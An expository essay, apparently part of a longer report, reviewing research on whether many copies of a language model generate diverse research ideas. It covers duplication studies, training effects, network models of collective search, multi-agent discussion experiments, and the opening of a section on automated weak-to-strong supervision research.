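The best-known figure on repetition comes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had it produce 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as factuality and coding. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the pool grew.

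The model repeated itself even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them, and each request included a different random selection of ten papers. Expert reviewers still rated its best ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers judge one idea at a time, so a pool of ideas can score well on novelty even if most of them are repeats.

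Reviewers gave the novelty ratings before anyone had tried the ideas. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out either an AI idea or a human one. Once reviewers saw the results, they rated the human ideas higher than the AI ideas on many of the measures.

A later study appears to show much less duplication. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, asked Claude Haiku for one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on the researcher's biography and publication titles. At the same threshold of 0.8, 22 of the 24 directions were distinct. The repeats were two pairs of proposals about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images.

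But a small pool contains few duplicates even if the model has a limited stock of ideas. Suppose a model has 200 equally common ideas, the number that survived in 2024. The expected number of distinct ideas among 24 random draws is

200 × (1 − (199/200)^24) ≈ 22.7

So the 22 that Xu and colleagues found are about what we would expect from the older result, even though their prompts described 24 different people in three research areas. This does not prove that nothing has improved, because the two studies used different models and covered different subjects. But it does mean that a test with a few dozen copies is weak evidence of what a thousand would do.

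The threshold also matters, and the 2024 study used 0.8, chosen after looking at examples. A different embedding model would score the same pairs differently, so this 0.8 is not equivalent to the 0.8 in *Artificial Hivemind*.

### How training can narrow output

A language model first learns to predict text people have written. If most writers compare time to a river, an accurate model will too, so some of the repetition may come directly from the training data.

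Preference tuning can make the copies' ideas even more alike. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes answers with high predicted scores more likely. Suppose a model gives one familiar idea 40% of the time and six others 10% each, and raters like the familiar one slightly better but don't judge the others to be bad. If tuning makes the familiar idea seven times as likely relative to each of the others, its share rises to 82%, and the effective number of ideas falls from 5.7 to 2.2.

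Jiang and colleagues found a reason to expect this. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and many different answers got similar average ratings. Reward models' scores tracked the human averages less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning will shift the language model towards that answer.

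However, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether tuning caused the repetition they measured. They list training data, memorised text and AI-written text among the other possible causes. Sampling the same model with identical prompts before and after preference tuning would help separate the effect of tuning from these other causes.

The evidence is more direct for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. In a 2026 study, Si and colleagues built a system that turned research ideas into code, ran the experiments, and reported the results. They used the results to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas for training a small language model faster and for improving how a model is taught mathematics.

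The average idea improved on both problems. In the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25% to 34% after 40 rounds of training, each with 256 ideas. But the score of the best idea in each round went up and down with no clear trend.

Meanwhile, the ideas became much less varied. After 68 rounds on the other problem, two changes accounted for 119 of the 128 ideas in a round, up from 51 at the start. The effective number of ideas was at most 2.9, even if the remaining nine were all different.

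The scoring rule explains much of this. An idea that failed to run scored zero, and complicated ideas failed more often. For example, a simple idea that runs 95% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy scores 47.5% on average, while a complicated one that runs 30% of the time and reaches 65% scores 19.5%. Training therefore favours the simple idea, even though the complicated one is more accurate when it runs. Ideas that the model seldom proposes also have fewer chances to earn a reward. The model also began to reason less before answering, which fits this explanation because ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often.

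This fits the suggestion that caution depends on how a laboratory rewards results, because here rewarding each idea on its own was enough to make a model prefer safe projects. Si and colleagues did not try rewarding only the best idea in a round. They briefly tried penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear early gain. They trained one mid-sized model with one standard algorithm, so other methods may do better. If a company narrows a model this way, all its copies will share the preference for safe projects.

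What to change next is itself open to dispute. *Eliciting Research Taste* describes how two models read a summary of these results and disagreed.

In this example from *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's choice was to change the training objective so that it would improve the best ideas. GPT-OSS 120B and the human researchers both chose a better system for running complicated ideas. One case cannot show how often models disagree, or whether two copies of Opus would have disagreed.

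### Human researchers crowd too

Human researchers also crowd into fashionable topics. In Kitcher's example, the chemists all choose crystallography, and large teams cite newer and more popular work than small ones do. The right comparison for a thousand copies is therefore a real human field, not a thousand researchers with entirely different ideas.

Tang and Yang made this kind of comparison, so their figure of 0.599 already includes any crowding among human papers within an area. The AI ideas were still closer together. They also covered less of what people went on to study. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most frequent keywords in each field's papers from the following year, while human papers that built on the same starting papers covered 36.5%. The agents were evidently not just following topics that were about to become popular.

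Two features of the comparison may still favour the humans or hide how much their ideas overlap. First, published papers have been filtered for novelty, since researchers may drop a project when they learn that someone else has already done it, and journals prefer new results. Researchers' initial ideas are probably more alike than the papers they publish. The AI ideas were not filtered in this way.

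Second, Tang and Yang spread their agents evenly over the areas they had sampled, while human researchers choose their own. If half of a field moves into one popular area, a measure of variety within areas won't show it. Copies free to choose their areas might crowd together even more, or less.

The other studies have no usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may just be reflecting human writing. They tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers and did not use them. In the 2024 study of research ideas, 49 experts wrote one idea each, with at most 11 on any topic. Even if people had only 200 equally common ideas per topic, 11 ideas would include hardly any duplicates.

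In a fairer test, several hundred researchers and the same number of separate copies would each write one proposal on the same question without seeing anyone else's. Judges who did not know who wrote each proposal could then sort them by main idea, which would give an effective number for each group.

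## Why might separated groups search better than one connected group?

Copies that work from one prompt converge on a few ideas even when they never communicate. If they can also read each other's results, they may lose what variety they have, or they may just learn faster. Researchers have studied the same question for groups of people, mostly with simulations, and in some of their models groups that communicate less do better. Whether these models apply to copies depends on what makes the simulated agents differ to begin with.

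### Searching a rugged landscape

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents working on a problem with many interacting parts. Such a problem can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. If the parts didn't interact, the landscape would have one peak, and any agent that kept moving uphill would reach it. Interactions make the landscape rugged, meaning that it has many peaks, and an agent on a low peak has to go down before it can reach a higher one by small steps.

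The agents start with different solutions. In each round, an agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is connected to and copies the best one if it beats its own. Otherwise it makes a small random change to its own solution and keeps the change if it helps.

Suppose one agent starts at a height of 40 on a hill that rises to 50, and another starts at 20 on a hill that rises to 90. If they are connected, the lower agent copies the higher one at once, and both end at 50. If news takes many rounds to travel between them, the lower agent may climb past 50 before it learns of the other's position, and the other will then copy it. This is why Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups did better early in the search and worse later.

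In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested the idea on 180 people with training in statistics. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model, for example of a company's weekly sales. The 14 available variables allowed 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's model. Each trial compared a group in which everyone was connected to everyone else with a group in which each person saw only four neighbours.

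After the first round, the average solution in the connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected group had the better solution in all eight trials, by an average of 20%. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the connected groups never did. People in both kinds of group tried new models equally often, so the advantage came from trying them in more varied places. Mild separation was enough, since a solution could still reach everyone in a less connected group of ten in three steps.

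However, the experiment enforced a central assumption of the theory by returning participants to their old model whenever a change made it worse. Nobody could work through worse models to reach a better one. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the opposite result from 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even on a problem that earlier theory suggested would favour slow ones.

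How people learn from each other may explain part of the conflict. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* describes a study in which well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution, and less connected groups did better when members copied the best one. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members chose randomly among solutions better than their own could beat groups whose members always chose the best. A laboratory with a common log could therefore keep some variety by changing what its agents copy, without cutting off communication.

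The effect may also depend on what the members share. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied how 16-person networks were connected. Dense clusters, in which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. This would favour sharing data but not interpretations. Copies, though, may interpret the same data the same way even if they work separately.

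### Giving up a good hypothesis too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied a different danger, in which a community abandons the better of two theories after some bad luck. He used a model by the economists Bala and Goyal, whose agents can be thought of as doctors who know that an old drug, A, works half the time but are unsure about a new drug, B. In Zollman's simulations, B works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random level of confidence in B. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, sees the results of any connected colleagues, and updates that confidence by Bayes' rule.

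A doctor who is 51% confident that treatment B is better than A tries B on 1,000 patients, and it works in 490. This result is slightly more likely if B is worse, so the doctor's confidence drops to 49% and they return to A. Even if B is better, results this poor or poorer occur about a quarter of the time. Treating patients with A gives no information about B, so once every doctor has returned to A, the community never learns that B is better.

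If early results for the better drug, B, are unlucky, everyone in a fully connected group sees them at once and may stop using it. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others, some doctors are likely to keep using B long enough for better results to come in. Zollman found that sparse networks settled on the better drug more often but took longer. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. But when doctors are stubborn and also communicate little, the group never settles on a drug.

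*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. With six doctors, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and it vanished when B worked 53% of the time or more. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977.

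Cutting communication therefore helps only when evidence is scarce and the two options are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues consider it better for the doctors to collect more data or sometimes try the drug they think is worse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents try the option they think is worse with a fixed probability. When that probability was 5%, a ring of eight agents did better than a connected group, but at 35% the connected group did better because everyone could use what each explorer found.

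### Varied solvers and the best solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, mainly ask whom to put in a group, rather than how its members should communicate. In the paper's simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The agent (1, 4, 11) checks the points one, four and eleven places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three points has a higher value.

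The agents take turns searching. Each starts from the point where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when none of them can improve on the current point. So a group gets stuck only where every member would.

Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 such agents by how well they did alone, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. In one typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 alone and the random ten averaged 85.6. Working together, the random agents averaged 94.53 over 50 runs and the best agents averaged 92.56. The best agents used similar numbers and tended to get stuck in the same places. With twenty agents in each group, the gap fell from about two points to one.

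Hong and Page also proved that a large random group of agents can outperform a group of the best ones. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that whenever one agent is stuck short of it some other agent can improve, and that one agent is better than all the rest. A large enough group drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include every kind of agent, and a group that does will always reach the best solution. But if one draws far more agents and keeps only the top performers, they will all be copies of the single best agent, so in the model the group gets stuck wherever that agent does.

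In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this result is trivial, because a group that contains the best agent and every other kind will beat a group that contains only the best one. She also gave a counterexample to the theorem as published. The theorem fails if two solutions can have equal value, because an agent can then move without improving anything. It holds if every solution has a different value.

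Thompson had two objections to the simulation. First, it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because no agent can look more than a few places ahead, so the whole pool will usually be stuck at the second-highest point. Second, if variety caused the random groups' success, groups chosen for maximum variety should do even better, but when she built such groups, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrates that randomness is useful in algorithms, which computer scientists had known for decades. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

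### A thousand copies and two methods

Suppose a company has a thousand copies of a model and two research methods. Method A succeeds 50% of the time, and every copy estimates this correctly. Method B succeeds 60% of the time, but training has left every copy with an estimate of 45%. If each copy picks the method that looks better, all thousand pick A, and so would a million. Sharing their data teaches them more about A but nothing about B, so their estimate of B stays at 45% and they keep picking A. Splitting them into two hundred isolated groups doesn't help either, because every group starts with the same estimates and also picks A.

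Zollman's doctors have some protection against this because their starting beliefs differ. If each of six doctors is equally likely to favour either drug at first, the chance that all six begin with A is 1 in 64. With a hundred doctors it is practically zero, which is partly why Rosenstock and colleagues found large groups so reliable. The copies all share one opinion, so a thousand are no safer than one. A ten-point difference between methods is also far outside the range in which sparse networks helped. A few hundred trials of B would probably settle the question, but no copy runs them.

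The company can break the lock by ordering one group to use B. How soon this changes the other copies' minds depends on how firmly they hold their estimate. Suppose it carries the weight of 20 earlier trials, 9 successes and 11 failures. After n trials of B with s successes, the new estimate is

(9 + s) / (20 + n)

If the group gets 60 successes in 100 trials, the estimate rises to 69/120, or 57.5%, and every copy that sees the results switches to B. If the earlier belief instead counted as much as 1,000 trials, the same results would raise the estimate only to 46.4%. Reaching 50% would take about 500 new trials at the same success rate.

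The group assigned to B must also stay on it when the early results are disappointing. With the weaker belief, the chance that B looks better than A is only 38% after ten trials, but 96% after a hundred. A group free to follow its own judgement would return to A before running any trials. After the trials, the other copies have to see the results, so the company needs to keep the groups' choices separate while sharing their data.

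Separation has a different effect if the copies start out hopeful enough to try B. Suppose they estimate its success rate at 55%, as if they had already seen 11 successes and 9 failures, and a copy gives up B for good once its estimate falls below 50%. That happens when new failures outnumber new successes by three. A copy working alone has a (0.4/0.6)³ chance, or about 30%, of ever reaching that point. So of a hundred isolated copies, about 30 end up on A and 70 on B, although they started out identical and differ only because they got different results. If the hundred share their results after every round, they all abandon B together about 1% of the time and otherwise all stay with it. Isolation almost guarantees that some copy keeps using B, but it leaves about 30 copies on the worse method until they share their results.

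Random sampling can also free a group that is stuck on the worse option. Suppose a thousand copies think A is better, but each still picks B 1% of the time. About ten copies then try B in each round, so the group has about 100 trials after ten rounds. If the copies share their data, that will usually be enough for all of them to switch. An isolated copy sampling at the same rate would need about 10,000 rounds to collect as many trials. Sharing is a great advantage here, as it was for the more exploratory agents in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model.

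How much noise helps depends on how often it changes the choice of method. Two copies may word their plans differently and still both choose A. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of picking B in each round, a thousand copies will take about a thousand rounds, on average, to try it once. Many methods also need sustained work before they show any benefit. If B takes twenty steps and a copy has a 1% chance of choosing it at each step, the copy will practically never finish, unless starting B makes it more likely to continue. A copy instructed to use B avoids this problem because it keeps choosing B at every step.

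### Do the results carry over to AI?

Singer and Garzino Demo think the case for varied groups is at least as strong for AI as for people. They argue that such groups consider more hypotheses, pursue unpopular ones for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. They write that "nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features", because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, which have many promising solutions that lead nowhere.

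One example is the cause of peptic ulcers. Early studies pointed to stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on bacteria anyway and eventually showed that they were the cause. If the researchers had been copies of one model that had all read the 1954 study and given it the same weight, there would have been no dissenters for separation to protect.

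Singer and Garzino Demo also expect disagreement to cause fewer problems in AI groups. They argue that people with different methods and assumptions misunderstand and irritate each other, while AI agents don't, and that agents running in parallel can quickly explore alternatives that would take people years. The point about friction seems right, but the time saved depends on the experiments. In the simulation with 100 agents, the ring needed 1,977 rounds and the connected group needed 20. If a round is a one-second calculation, the ring's delay hardly matters. If it is a week-long training run, the connected group finishes in 20 weeks and the ring in 38 years.

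Their argument is about groups whose members differ, and they rely on Hong and Page's theorem without addressing Thompson's objections to it. The theorem gives little guidance either way for copies of one model, because it assumes that extra copies add nothing. Thompson calls this assumption artificial because it rules out any sensible division of work. She writes that ten copies of an algorithm sent to paint a house "will paint the same wall ten times over". But a company can send each copy to a different wall. In Hong and Page's own simulation, 2,000 copies of a single agent, each starting from a different point on the circle, would together check every point and always find the highest.

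Lazer and Friedman's model is closer to the case of AI copies because all its agents follow the same rule. They differ only in their starting points and the random changes they try, but those differences are enough for slow communication to improve results on a rugged problem. A company could create similar conditions by assigning each group a different starting point and sharing results between groups only after each has had time to develop its own. If every group starts from the same solution, slower communication can preserve only the differences that arise from random changes and experimental results.

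## Does discussion between copies narrow their ideas as the group grows?

Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents follow a fixed rule and can only copy each other's solutions. Agents built on language models can also criticise each other, defer to a leader or agree too quickly. In several studies, such agents discussed problems and proposed ideas in groups of varying size and structure. In groups of two to eight, adding members does not clearly narrow the pool of ideas. The structure of the discussion seems to matter more, although some results conflict.

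### Fifty groups with one proposal each

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which collected over 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics, such as causal reasoning and robotics. In most runs, three agents discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. All three usually ran DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024. The researchers ran 50 groups per topic for each way of arranging the agents, and the groups never communicated with each other.

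They measured the variety of each set of 50 proposals with the Vendi score, which counts the effective number of different ideas, allowing for partial overlap between them. As a check, five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets and said which was more varied. Their majority view agreed with the score in 87% of cases.

When Chen and colleagues increased the groups from three agents to seven, the average score rose 7.4%, from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics. But they put more weight on the score divided by the number of agents, which fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They take this as a sign that added agents increasingly repeat the others.

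This ratio falls mostly because it divides the score by group size. Each score covers 50 proposals, one per group, whether the groups have three agents or seven. If the score had stayed at 3.09, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44. In the experiment, 350 agents in groups of seven produced slightly more variety than 150 agents in groups of three. That is a small gain for 200 extra agents, but it doesn't show that larger discussions narrow the pool.

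A fairer comparison would use the same number of agents for each group size. In groups of three, 350 agents could write 116 proposals instead of 50. We can estimate the effect on the score from the average distance between two proposals on the same topic, which was 0.185. Fifty proposals exactly this far apart would score about 3.25, so a score near 3 does not mean that the groups had only three ideas. With 116 proposals, the score would be about 3.8. This gain is bigger than the one from larger groups, but the estimate assumes that the extra proposals differ as much as the first fifty. They may not, since copies that never communicate also repeat themselves more as the pool grows.

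Chen and colleagues also tracked the ideas within each discussion. With each round, the average position of the group's ideas moved less, while the individual ideas spread further from it. The agents seem to have settled on a direction and then worked out variations on it. Fifty groups can each do this and still produce similar proposals if they all settle on the same direction. Chen and colleagues call the loss of variety through interaction "diversity collapse" and attribute it mainly to how the agents are connected.

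### Leaders, experts and beginners

Changing the agents' roles made a bigger difference than adding agents. Chen and colleagues gave agents different instructions to create five kinds of group, each with three agents running the same model. The table shows how varied the proposals were and how DeepSeek-V3 rated a sample of 60 from each kind of group on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Group | Variety, all topics pooled | Variety within a topic | Novelty | Workability |
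|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from three fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were 74% more varied than the experts' in the pooled scores, but only 25% more varied within a topic. The experts' proposals must therefore have been unusually similar across topics. A simple explanation is that their instructions made every expert group an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. "Clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale" were among the most common words in their proposals' titles. A group like this will tend to turn any machine-learning topic into a medical project, even if its members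 disagree freely.

Evidence of deference is more direct in the groups with a leader. In about 61% of their sessions, a collaborator opened with a phrase such as "Building on", while phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. The collaborators' contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's first message, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's message in the student groups. In one discussion of causal reasoning, a "student" raised a new problem by asking how researchers can test causal assumptions when they don't know which variables affect which. On the same topic, a collaborator in a group with a leader began by building on the leader's framing.

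But the prompt told the collaborators to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, so they deferred partly because they were told to. They also wrote only 337 words per session, compared with 1,203 in the student groups. Each contribution added about as much new material as a student's did, so the student groups may have explored more partly because they wrote more.

The word "senior" does not seem to narrow ideas by itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the leader and let three agents talk as equals, agents described as senior produced slightly more varied proposals than those described as junior (3.02 against 2.89). Whether the instructions were directive or open-ended also made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that expertise narrows ideas only when combined with hierarchy.

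Chen and colleagues compared leaderless senior researchers with groups that had a leader. The groups with a leader scored lower at all three temperatures, by 18% to 26%. This comparison is close to the test of hierarchy proposed earlier. It suggests that a leader can narrow the ideas of copies even though they all have the same knowledge, because one copy's choice binds the others.

However, the other results conflict with this. In the pooled scores, groups with a leader score higher than the leaderless seniors. Another comparison in the paper implies a within-topic score of 1.66 for the leaderless groups, instead of 3.09, which would make them the least varied of all. Leaderless groups also scored lower at a temperature of 0.7 (3.09) than at 0.3 (3.39) or 1.0 (3.45), although more random sampling should normally increase variety steadily. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier batch, so something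 else may have changed between batches. A difference of 0.3 between batches would be larger than the whole gain from increasing the groups from three agents to seven.

The quality ratings suggest a trade-off with variety. The experts' proposals were the least varied but were rated highest for novelty and overall quality. The students' proposals were the most varied and the most workable, but were rated lowest for novelty. The gap in overall quality was only 0.6 points, with the experts at 8.50 and the students at 7.88. The same model wrote and rated the proposals, and the doctoral students judged only their variety. A model may overrate the kind of ambitious language it tends to write, and it would take human reviewers to tell whether that happened here.

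### Writing alone first

Groups can protect variety by having everyone write down ideas before anyone speaks. Human groups use a version of this called the nominal group technique. Chen and colleagues tried it with agents, which wrote alone in the first round, discussed their ideas in the next few and then produced a proposal. These agents' ideas started out more varied than those of agents in an ordinary discussion.

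The advantage did not last until the final proposals. Groups of senior researchers whose members wrote alone first scored 2.67, compared with 3.13 for groups whose members saw the whole discussion from the start, and they scored lower on all 20 topics. Groups of first-year students scored nearly the same under the two procedures, at 2.20 and 2.24. Expert groups running GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, scored 2.53 when members wrote alone first and 2.82 when they saw the whole discussion. Both were well above the 1.66 that GPT-5.1 scored in the standard form of discussion.

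So for this model, writing alone first was better than one kind of discussion and worse than another. The results don't support the idea that less communication always preserves more variety. But they aren't closely comparable to the simulations, which used larger groups and many more rounds. Different first drafts also help only if the proposal preserves their differences. If each group's drafts include the same attractive idea and the agent writing the proposal always picks it, the pool will be narrow however varied the drafts were.

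Chen and colleagues also divided groups into subgroups, which they reshuffled at random each round. Agents saw only the discussions they had taken part in, and a leader wrote the proposal from the last few rounds. In the second half of the discussion, agents in subgroups criticised each other more than agents in the standard form did. Variety also rose midway. But more criticism within groups doesn't guarantee more variety between them, because fifty groups could each argue over their ideas and still submit the same plan.

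Subgroups made the proposals less varied when the agents ran o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues suggest that outside coordination may interfere with the reasoning such a model does by itself. They call the comparison between models illustrative, because the agents running different models also had different roles.

The roles and the form of discussion had a large effect on both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 in expert groups but 2.87 in student groups, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 2.76. These scores cast doubt on the paper's suggestion that GPT-5.1's training has given it such strong preferences that it stays in a narrow range of ideas whatever the arrangement.

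### Why other studies of group size disagree

In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that ideas became less distinct as teams grew from two agents to eight. Each team started from a published paper on language processing, and each agent had the research background of one of the paper's authors. In each of three rounds, the agents searched the literature, proposed ideas and scored them. A model then compared the ideas in pairs, and the winners went into the next round along with the criticism they had received.

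Chen and Zhang counted an idea as unique if its similarity to every other idea was below 0.8. The share of unique ideas fell as teams grew, while the share that differed from existing papers stayed low and showed no clear trend. About 25% of the ideas from teams of four to seven won all five of their comparisons, against about 20% for smaller teams and for teams of eight. Each team size had only five starting papers, and these differed from size to size, so the small differences in quality may reflect the papers rather than team size.

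At least part of the decline in uniqueness comes from larger teams producing more ideas, which gives each idea more chances to match another. Teams of eight produced an average of 126 ideas per round, and teams of two produced 75. If 90% of 75 ideas were unique, and the chance that any two ideas match stayed the same, we would expect about 84% of 126 ideas to be unique. The decline therefore doesn't prove that agents in larger teams think more alike.

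A single agent using the same search method produced more varied and more novel ideas than the teams, but fewer of high quality. Repeated selection may help explain this, because it can lead a team to keep refining a winning idea instead of drawing on new papers. Chen and Zhang traced one team's idea, which began as a way for agents to weigh each other's confidence and ended as a plan for drone swarms in disaster response. In the first round, 12% of the technical terms and other elements in the idea came from the previous version. This share rose to 43% in the second round and 78% in the third, when only 5% came from newly retrieved papers.

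Additional critics had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose research ideas, criticise them and revise them. Without criticism, 69% of the ideas survived a filter that removed near duplicates. The share rose to 77% with one critic and 80% with three, then fell to 79% with four. Repeating the cycle of criticism and revision helped more, and 86% survived after four cycles.

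Every arrangement produced the same number of ideas, so pool size does not distort this comparison. But revision also adds detail, which can make two texts less similar even if their central idea is the same. Extra critics did not improve quality either. When GPT-4 compared the versions with more critics to the version with one, ideas from the versions with more critics never filled more than half of the top places.

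| Study | What grew | Pool compared | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Agents in a discussion, from three to seven | 50 proposals per topic, one from each group | Rose by 7.4% |
| Chen and Zhang | Agents who each add ideas, from two to eight | A pool that grows with the team | Share of unique ideas fell |
| Ueda and colleagues | Critics, from one to four | The same number of ideas each time | Share surviving the filter rose from 77% to 79% |

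The studies also used different models, but the bigger problem is that an extra agent did a different job in each. Depending on the study, it joined a conversation that led to a single proposal, added its own ideas to the pool, or only criticised what another copy had written, so no general rule about "more agents" could cover all three.

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential earlier system that was scored in a way that could hide whether ideas narrowed. Its virtual scientists had the research histories of real ones. A leader invited collaborators, the team agreed on a topic and discussed ideas, and the members voted for the idea they found most novel. The teams scored 13.8% higher than a single agent on how well their abstracts matched research published later, and 44.1% higher on a measure of potential impact. But a team can match later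 research simply by joining a trend, so if every team joined the same one, they could all score well while the pool of ideas became narrower.

None of these experiments had more than eight agents in a group. We can't assume their results extend to a thousand, because a thousand agents could not all read everything the others wrote. They would need summaries, subgroups or managers, so the group's structure would have to change.

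### How novel ideas can come from a narrow pool

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from language-model teams with 341 ideas from human teams. The tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and five people rated them without knowing where they came from. The AI ideas averaged 0.53 for novelty and the human ideas 0.31, but the two sets were about equally useful.

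The human teams were mostly students and job seekers with up to twelve minutes per task, so the study doesn't compare agents with professional researchers. But its results count against the view that discussion between agents makes each idea bland. Without discussion, teams running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.21 for creativity, which Hu and colleagues defined as novelty times usefulness. The score rose to 0.31 when the agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. Discussion made little difference for o3, a reasoning model, at its highest setting. Teams of six did no better than teams of three, whether the members were people or agents.

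Hu and colleagues also found that wide-ranging conversations led to more creative ideas, in both human and AI teams. One AI team's discussion of plastic waste moved from financial incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms, and its final idea scored 0.55. Another team kept refining a single concept and scored 0.09. The scores measure how good each team's idea was, not how much it differed from other teams' ideas, so all the teams could have moved from incentives to living organisms and still scored well.

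Discussion could improve the typical idea while narrowing the pool. Suppose a copy working alone thinks of one clever and unusual idea half the time, and each of five others 10% of the time. The effective number of ideas among many such copies is about 4.5. Now suppose the copies work in groups, where each member suggests one idea and the group picks the best. If every copy recognises the clever idea as the best, a group will choose it whenever at least one member has thought of it.

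A group of three then proposes the clever idea 87.5% of the time, and a group of seven 99.2% of the time. The effective number of ideas falls to 1.8 for groups of three and 1.1 for groups of seven. Reviewers who judge one proposal at a time could find each one novel even though most are the same, as with the research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The copies' shared taste both improves the individual proposals and narrows the pool.

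How a group chooses among ideas affects variety as much as its members' shared taste does. If each group picked one of its members' ideas at random, the effective number would stay at 4.5 whatever the group's size. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, variety rose slightly between three agents and seven, so those groups were not simply picking a shared favourite. A laboratory could still produce this kind of narrowing if it used the same model to select the best idea in every group, even if the groups never communicated.

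It is also unclear how much of the measured variety would be useful, because nobody carried out the proposals. Of the weak ones Chen and Zhang examined, one was built around a component that the chosen model does not have. Another, for monitoring industrial machinery, combined so many techniques that a study could hardly have tested any of them properly.

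## What happens when parallel copies carry out real research?

Unlike the agents in the discussion studies, agents that run experiments can find out which ideas work. That gives them a reason to drop weak ideas, but it also gives every copy a reason to join whichever method is ahead. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, small groups of copies worked on problems that were scored automatically. Sharing results usually helped, but the copies also crowded into a few methods, repeated each other's work and sometimes stopped trying long before their budgets ran out.

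### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. People may eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers studied this on a small scale, with a weak model as the teacher and a stronger one as the student. The teacher labels the training examples, sometimes incorrectly. The copies had to find a way to train the student to do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

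In the main version of the task, the student reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

where S is the student's performance, T the teacher's, and C the performance of a student that learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student with correct labels 80%, a student that reaches 75% without them has a PGR of 0.75.

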